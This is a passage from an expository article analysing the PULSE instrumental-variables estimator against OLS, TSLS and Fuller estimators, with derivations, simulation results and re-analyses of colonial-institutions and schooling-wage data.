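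ℓ_IV(PULSE) ≤ (Q/n) × ℓ_OLS(TSLS).

The OLS loss of TSLS converges to a finite number, so the right-hand side goes to zero. In the population, only the causal coefficient has a TSLS loss of zero, so the estimate must approach it.

### The large-sample cost

The same bound implies that the error of PULSE shrinks like 1/√n, as that of TSLS does, but with a larger constant. Jakobsen and Peters do not derive that constant, so the following calculation derives it from the definition of PULSE for one regressor, one strong instrument and a threshold of 3.84.

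Near the TSLS estimate, T is approximately the squared distance from that estimate, measured in standard errors. The test therefore accepts approximately the coefficients within 1.96 standard errors of TSLS, the usual 95% confidence interval. With confounding, the gap between OLS and TSLS does not close as the interval shrinks, so the test eventually rejects OLS. PULSE is then the end of the interval nearest OLS.

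This gives PULSE the same variance as TSLS plus a bias of about 1.96 standard errors. Its mean squared error is therefore about 4.8 times that of TSLS (1 + 1.96²), and it would need almost five times as many observations to match it. The PULSE estimate falls on the OLS side of the true value in about 97.5% of samples.

The gap 1 − κ shrinks too slowly for PULSE to meet Londschien's condition for the usual normal limit. The condition requires √n(1 − κ) to tend to zero, but in the two-equation model it tends to 3.92. A conventional 95% interval around PULSE, using the standard error of TSLS, would cover the true value only about half the time. The set of accepted coefficients is a valid confidence region and contains the PULSE estimate, so it is the natural region to report instead.

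Exogenous regressors increase the mean squared error of PULSE relative to TSLS. A single one, even an intercept, raises the threshold to 5.99, which puts PULSE about 2.45 standard errors from TSLS and makes its mean squared error seven times that of TSLS. A higher p_min reduces this ratio. At p_min = 0.5, with one instrument and no exogenous regressors, the distance is 0.67 standard errors and the mean squared error is 1.45 times that of TSLS.

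I can't conclude from this how well PULSE performs in small samples or with weak instruments, where TSLS can be so variable that it is worth accepting some bias to reduce the variance. But I would hesitate to recommend PULSE for a large dataset with a strong instrument.

 For such data TSLS is the better choice.

### Comparison with a Hausman pre-test

Researchers could already use the Hausman test to choose between OLS and TSLS. The test rejects OLS when the two estimates differ by more than sampling error would explain. Researchers who use it as a pre-test report TSLS if it rejects OLS, and OLS otherwise.

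PULSE also begins by testing OLS, but with a version of the Anderson-Rubin test. If the test rejects OLS, PULSE moves only to the edge of the set of coefficients the test accepts, not all the way to TSLS. In the just-identified case, a small change in the data therefore changes PULSE only slightly, while the pre-test estimate can jump between OLS and TSLS.

In the two-equation model with π = 1, the variance of TSLS is 1/n, and the Hausman test uses 1/(2n) as the variance of OLS. The Hausman statistic is the squared gap between the estimates divided by the difference of these variances, or 0.0625/(1/(2n)) = n/8. It exceeds the critical value of 3.84 at 31 observations, while the test in PULSE does not reject OLS until there are 54. At n = 50, the pre-test estimator therefore gives the TSLS estimate of 1, and PULSE gives the OLS estimate of 1.25.

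The pre-test does better here, and in large samples with confounding it avoids the drawback of PULSE because it almost always selects TSLS. It is weakest near the threshold. With around 31 observations, sampling error would lead it to select OLS in roughly half of all samples and TSLS in the rest. When the instrument is weak, a rejection also leaves the researcher with TSLS, whose instability was the original problem.

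### Fewer instruments than regressors

PULSE is also defined in the under-identified case. Jakobsen and Peters expect that, as the sample grows, it converges to the best predictor among the coefficients that leave the residuals uncorrelated with the instruments, but they prove consistency only for identified models.

Their example has one instrument A, a hidden variable H and two regressors:

X₁ = ηA + δ₁H + ε₁, Y = βX₁ + δ₂H + ε_Y and X₂ = γY + ε₂.

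A, H and the noise terms are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. X₁ is a cause of Y, and X₂ is an effect of Y. Earlier methods look for a subset of the regressors whose least-squares residuals are uncorrelated with A, but in general no such subset exists here.

If all five constants are 1, a one-unit increase in A changes the average residual by 1 with no regressors, by −1/3 with X₁ alone, by 1/8 with X₂ alone and by −1/8 with both. None of the four regressions removes the influence of A.

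PULSE can choose coefficients that no least-squares regression on a subset would give. For coefficients α₁ and α₂, the residuals are uncorrelated with A exactly when α₁ = (1 − γα₂)β. If γ = δ₂ = 1, the residual on this line is (1 − α₂)(H + ε_Y) − α₂ε₂, with variance

2(1 − α₂)² + α₂².

This is smallest at α₂ = 2/3, so the population PULSE coefficients are (β/3, 2/3) and the residual variance is 2/3. The causal coefficients (β, 0) lie on the same line but give a residual variance of 2. PULSE predicts much better because X₂ carries information about H and ε_Y.

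The coefficients (β/3, 2/3) do not measure causal effects, since changing X₂ would not change Y. Their advantage is in predicting Y when A shifts. Peters (2022), in *Distribution Generalization in Under-identified Causal Models*, explains that the best predictor among those with residuals uncorrelated with A also has the smallest worst-case error over interventions of any size on A. With all constants equal to 1, OLS on both regressors has a slightly lower error in the training data than PULSE, 0.625 against 0.667. If someone fixes A at a value more than about 1.9 from zero, OLS does worse, while the error of PULSE stays at 0.667.

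That protection does not cover interventions on X₂. If someone sets X₂ to zero, X₂ no longer carries information about Y. The causal coefficients still have an error of 2, but the error of the PULSE coefficients rises above 2 when β and δ₁ are positive.

Jakobsen and Peters also simulated 1,000 models of this form with randomly drawn constants and 50 observations per sample. They compared PULSE with the natural extension of TSLS, which chooses the best predictor among the coefficients that make the sample TSLS loss exactly zero. The mean squared error of PULSE in estimating the population coefficients, summed over both, was 50% lower on average. Requiring a sample correlation of exactly zero fits some of the noise, and PULSE avoids this by accepting any correlation that the test cannot distinguish from zero.

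## How does PULSE perform in simulations and on real data?

In simulations, PULSE estimates causal effects more accurately than TSLS and the Fuller estimators mainly when the instruments are weak and there is little confounding, but OLS is even more accurate under those conditions. In three well-known economic data sets, PULSE returns the OLS estimate in most cases. In at least one case, it does so more because of how the test counts variables than because evidence against OLS is lacking.

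### One regressor

Jakobsen and Peters simulated the two-equation model with 1 to 30 equally strong instruments and a true effect of 1. The disturbances were normal, with a correlation ρ between 0.1 and 0.9, and the instruments explained between 0.01% and 30% of the variance of X. Combined with sample sizes of 50, 100 and 150, these choices gave 1,080 settings. For each setting, they drew 15,000 samples and compared PULSE at p_min = 0.05 with OLS, TSLS, Fuller(1) and Fuller(4). The fallback for PULSE was Fuller(4).

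Most of these settings have weak instruments. If q instruments explain a share R² of the variance of X, the expected first-stage F is about 1 + nR²/(q(1 − R²)). This is below 10 in roughly nine-tenths of the combinations of n, q and R².

PULSE had a smaller mean squared error than TSLS and both Fuller estimators mostly where F was below 10 and ρ was at most 0.2. With the weakest instruments, it also did better than them at higher values of ρ. OLS did better than PULSE where the instruments were weak and confounding was low. With strong confounding, PULSE did better than OLS, and the gap grew as the instruments became stronger.

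A calculation for one of the settings, with 100 observations and a single instrument that explains 1% of the variance of X, helps to explain this pattern. At ρ = 0.2, OLS has a bias of about 0.2 and a root mean squared error of about 0.22, while the usual formula gives TSLS a standard error of about 1. The test has almost no power, so PULSE equals OLS in about 95% of samples and, like OLS, has a smaller error than TSLS. In the remaining samples, PULSE differs from OLS mostly because of noise, so OLS does slightly better.

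At ρ = 0.9 the bias of OLS is 0.89. Stronger confounding is easier to detect, because it raises the correlation between the OLS residuals and the instrument and makes the residuals smaller. With population moments, T rises from 0.04 at ρ = 0.2 to 4.05, just above the threshold of 3.84. PULSE therefore differs from OLS in about half of samples and removes some of the bias.

PULSE was generally more biased than TSLS and Fuller and less biased than OLS, so its advantage in mean squared error comes from its smaller variance. Its interquartile range was also smaller than that of TSLS and Fuller, except in a few cases with very strong confounding. The interquartile range is a useful comparison because a few extreme estimates can't distort it, and because TSLS with one or two instruments has no finite mean squared error.

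### Does PULSE have a finite mean squared error?

Jakobsen and Peters did not prove that PULSE has finite second moments, although their simulated errors were stable. For normal data, a short argument fills the gap. When the test rejects OLS, T equals the threshold Q at the PULSE estimate, so the OLS loss there is n/Q times the TSLS loss. The TSLS loss of PULSE is no larger than that of OLS, which in turn is no larger than the OLS loss of OLS. Hence

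ℓ_OLS(PULSE) ≤ (n/Q) × ℓ_OLS(OLS).

With one regressor, the OLS loss of PULSE exceeds that of OLS by the squared distance between the estimates times the mean square of X. This gives

(PULSE − OLS)² ≤ (n/Q) × ℓ_OLS(OLS)/(mean of X²).

In the simulated model, the right-hand side of the bound and the square of the OLS estimate both have finite means with three or more observations. The fallback, Fuller(4), has finite second moments when the noise is normal. The mean squared errors in the one-regressor simulations are therefore finite. The bound is far too loose to indicate how large they are, and heavy-tailed data would need a separate argument.

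Lane (2026), in *The moment is here*, proves a related result for fuzzy regression discontinuity designs, in which crossing a cutoff, such as a pass mark, changes the probability of treatment by less than one. The usual estimator for these designs has no finite mean. Lane constructs an analogue of the K-class and shows that fixing its parameter at any value below 1 makes the moments finite, because the denominator can't reach zero. This argument does not directly apply to PULSE, because its κ varies from sample to sample and can come arbitrarily close to 1.

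### Two regressors

With two regressors, each estimator has a matrix of mean squared errors. One estimator beats another in the full matrix sense if its mean squared error is at least as small for every weighted combination of the two coefficients. A weaker standard compares the trace, the sum of the two coefficients' mean squared errors.

Jakobsen and Peters generated 10,000 random models with two instruments and drew 5,000 samples of 50 observations from each. PULSE beat Fuller(4) in the full matrix sense in 4.6% of the models and Fuller(1) in 9.2%. Neither Fuller estimator beat PULSE in any model. To check whether the 461 wins over Fuller(4) were due to chance, they simulated those models again with 25,000 samples each, and PULSE won again in 445 of them.

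Fuller(4) never beat PULSE, but this doesn't show that PULSE is the safer choice. If PULSE estimates even one combination of the coefficients more precisely, Fuller(4) doesn't count as beating it, however badly PULSE does on the rest. In 95.4% of the models, PULSE was better than Fuller(4) for some combinations and worse for others. Against OLS, PULSE won in 1% of the models and lost in about 3%.

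For each row of the table below, another experiment fixed the strength of confounding and drew 5,000 sets of instrument strengths. The measure of confounding is the square root of the share of the variance of Y's disturbance that the regressors' disturbances can predict. A value of 0.2 means they can predict 4% of the variance, and 0.8 means 64%.

| Confounding | Correlation between the regressors' disturbances | PULSE beats Fuller(4) in the full matrix sense | PULSE beats Fuller(4) by trace |
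|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 48% | 87% |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 32% | 92% |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.6% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8% | 28% |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.1% | 13% |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.1% | 16% |

The percentages depend on how the instrument strengths were drawn, so they can't be read as probabilities for a particular data set. Still, they fall steeply between 0.2 and 0.5. Judged by trace, Fuller(4) already does better in most models when the regressors' disturbances predict a quarter of the variance of Y's disturbance.

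### Colonial institutions

In 2001, Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson used data from 64 former colonies to study how much secure property rights raise national income. The outcome is the logarithm of GDP per head in 1995, and the regressor is an index of protection against expropriation. They used the mortality of early European settlers as an instrument because rich countries may be able to afford better institutions. Their theory was that colonisers built more extractive institutions where few Europeans could settle.

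Jakobsen and Peters re-estimated eight of the study's models. M1 has no controls, and M2 adds latitude. M3 and M4 repeat M1 and M2 without Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States. M5 and M6 repeat them without Africa, and M7 and M8 repeat them with indicators for continents.

| Model | OLS | PULSE | Fuller(4) | TSLS | T at PULSE | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 0.522 | 0.658 | 0.858 | 0.944 | 5.99 | 5.99 |
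| M2 | 0.468 | 0.583 | 0.846 | 0.996 | 7.81 | 7.81 |
| M3 | 0.487 | 0.743 | 0.993 | 1.281 | 5.99 | 5.99 |
| M4 | 0.471 | 0.629 | 0.927 | 1.212 | 7.81 | 7.81 |
| M5 | 0.482 | 0.482 | 0.557 | 0.578 | 1.18 | 5.99 |
| M6 | 0.466 | 0.466 | 0.548 | 0.576 | 1.16 | 7.81 |
| M7 | 0.424 | 0.424 | 0.741 | 0.982 | 10.77 | 11.07 |
| M8 | 0.401 | 0.401 | 0.706 | 1.107 | 9.75 | 12.59 |

In M1, one more point on the index raises GDP per head by 69% according to OLS, 93% according to PULSE and 157% according to TSLS. The PULSE coefficient is 26% above that of OLS and 30% below that of TSLS. (The paper's text gives the second figure as 34%, which does not match its table.)

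The published estimates are also enough to compare M1 with the simulations. In a just-identified model with one regressor, the position of the Fuller estimate between OLS and TSLS depends only on κ and the strength of the instrument. In M1, this position implies that settler mortality explains about 27% of the variance of the index, which corresponds to a first-stage F of about 23. If the TSLS estimate is right, the correlation between the two disturbances is about −0.77. With an instrument this strong and this much confounding, M1 is well outside the region where PULSE did best in the simulations. I would therefore trust the Fuller estimate more, provided that settler mortality is a valid instrument, which economists have disputed.

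M7 shows how little it can mean that the test accepts OLS. T is 10.77, just below the threshold of 11.07 (a p-value of about 0.056). OLS residuals are always uncorrelated with the regressors, so the intercept and the three continent indicators contribute nothing to T. All of the 10.77 comes from settler mortality, but the threshold allows for five variables.

Londschien describes the common alternative of first regressing the controls out of every other variable. That leaves one instrument and a threshold of 3.84, and the test then rejects OLS decisively. By my calculation from the published figures, PULSE would be about 0.60 instead of 0.42. Two researchers with the same data and p_min could therefore report quite different PULSE estimates just because they treat the controls differently. M8 has the same problem, but M5 and M6 don't, because the test accepts OLS either way.

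### Returns to schooling

PULSE also returned the OLS estimate in both studies of schooling and wages that Jakobsen and Peters re-examined. One is Joshua Angrist and Alan Krueger's 1991 study of 329,509 American men born in the 1930s. Compulsory schooling laws let pupils leave at a certain age, so the time of year a boy was born affected how long he had to stay in school. To use this effect, Angrist and Krueger combined quarter and year of birth into 30 instruments.

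In the simplest of the four models, a year of schooling adds 0.071 to the log weekly wage according to OLS, 0.089 according to TSLS and 0.093 according to Fuller(4). T is 26.9, far below the threshold of 55.8. It is also below 43.8, the threshold for a test that counted only the 30 instruments, so the treatment of the controls makes no difference here. T would average about 30 if the OLS coefficient were the true effect, so this test gives no sign of confounding.

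In the other study, Card's, the test accepted OLS in both models. In the similar specification that Londschien uses, the TSLS estimate is about twice the OLS estimate, so the choice between them matters a lot. Jakobsen and Peters leave open whether confounding in the two schooling studies is weak or the instruments are too weak or too numerous for the test to detect it, so these results are not evidence for OLS.

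### Predicting the most extreme countries

Jakobsen and Peters also used the colonial data for a rough check of the robustness theorem. They removed the countries with the highest and lowest settler mortality, fitted M1 to the rest and predicted income in the removed countries. They did this for 15 splits, holding out between 4 and 32 countries. The table gives the mean squared prediction error for five of these splits.

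| Countries held out | OLS | PULSE | Fuller(4) | TSLS | κ of PULSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.21 | 0.32 | 0.86 | 2.04 | 0.83 |
| 12 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 1.03 | 0.44 |
| 20 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0 |
| 26 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.03 | 0.67 |
| 32 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.99 | 0.63 |

Fuller(4) alone had the smallest error in six of the 15 splits, PULSE in four, OLS in two and TSLS in one. OLS and PULSE tied for first in another split, and TSLS and Fuller(4) tied in the remaining one. When Jakobsen and Peters instead held out a random tenth of the countries 1,000 times, so that there was no shift, OLS predicted best in 65.9% of cases, PULSE in 21.8%, and TSLS and Fuller(4) in about 6% each.

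The theorem would lead one to expect this contrast, since estimators between OLS and TSLS did better when the instrument took more extreme values. But the evidence is weak. The 15 splits overlap heavily, because each holds out the previous split's countries plus two more. Individual countries also have a large influence. The OLS error rises from 0.21 with four countries held out to 0.83 with six, so the two added countries must have squared errors of about 2 on average. Finally, nobody intervened on settler mortality, so countries at the extremes may differ from the rest in many other ways, which the theorem does not cover.

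The results also support Fuller(4) more than PULSE. In a just-identified model, Fuller's κ depends only on the sample size and the number of exogenous variables, so the theorem applies to Fuller(4) at any given sample size. In these splits κ was between 0.87 and 0.93, which protects against mean squares of the instrument about 8 to 15 times those in the training data.

PULSE's κ depends instead on whether the test can detect confounding, which is unrelated to the size of the coming shift. In the six splits with 14 to 24 countries held out, the test accepted OLS and κ fell to zero. Fuller(4) predicted better than PULSE in five of those six. With 20 countries held out, PULSE's error was about a third larger than Fuller(4)'s.

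### When to use PULSE

PULSE makes most sense for a researcher with a small sample and a weak instrument who wants a single estimate of the effect and believes that confounding is probably modest. Such a researcher can measure the strength of the instrument but, because it is weak, can't measure the strength of confounding well. Someone confident that confounding is slight would do better with OLS, and someone who expects it to be severe would usually do better with Fuller(4). For those in between, PULSE is a compromise whose value depends on how likely they think slight and severe confounding are.

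PULSE is also a poor remedy for the bias towards OLS that TSLS has when there are many weak instruments. LIML offsets this bias, whereas PULSE adds to it because its κ is below 1 unless it uses its fallback.

All the simulations used disturbances with constant variance, so they offer little guidance when the variance depends on the instruments. Qu and Kwon note that LIML and Fuller can become inconsistent in that situation. PULSE's chi-squared threshold also relies on constant variance, so it isn't clear which estimator would be affected more.

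A confidence set is more useful than any of these estimates for judging whether there is an effect or how large it could be. Londschien describes several tests that remain valid with weak instruments, including versions for a single coefficient. PULSE can still be informative alongside such a set. In M1, for example, a reader may doubt the large TSLS estimate, but even the accepted coefficient closest to OLS implies a 93% rise in income for each point of the index.
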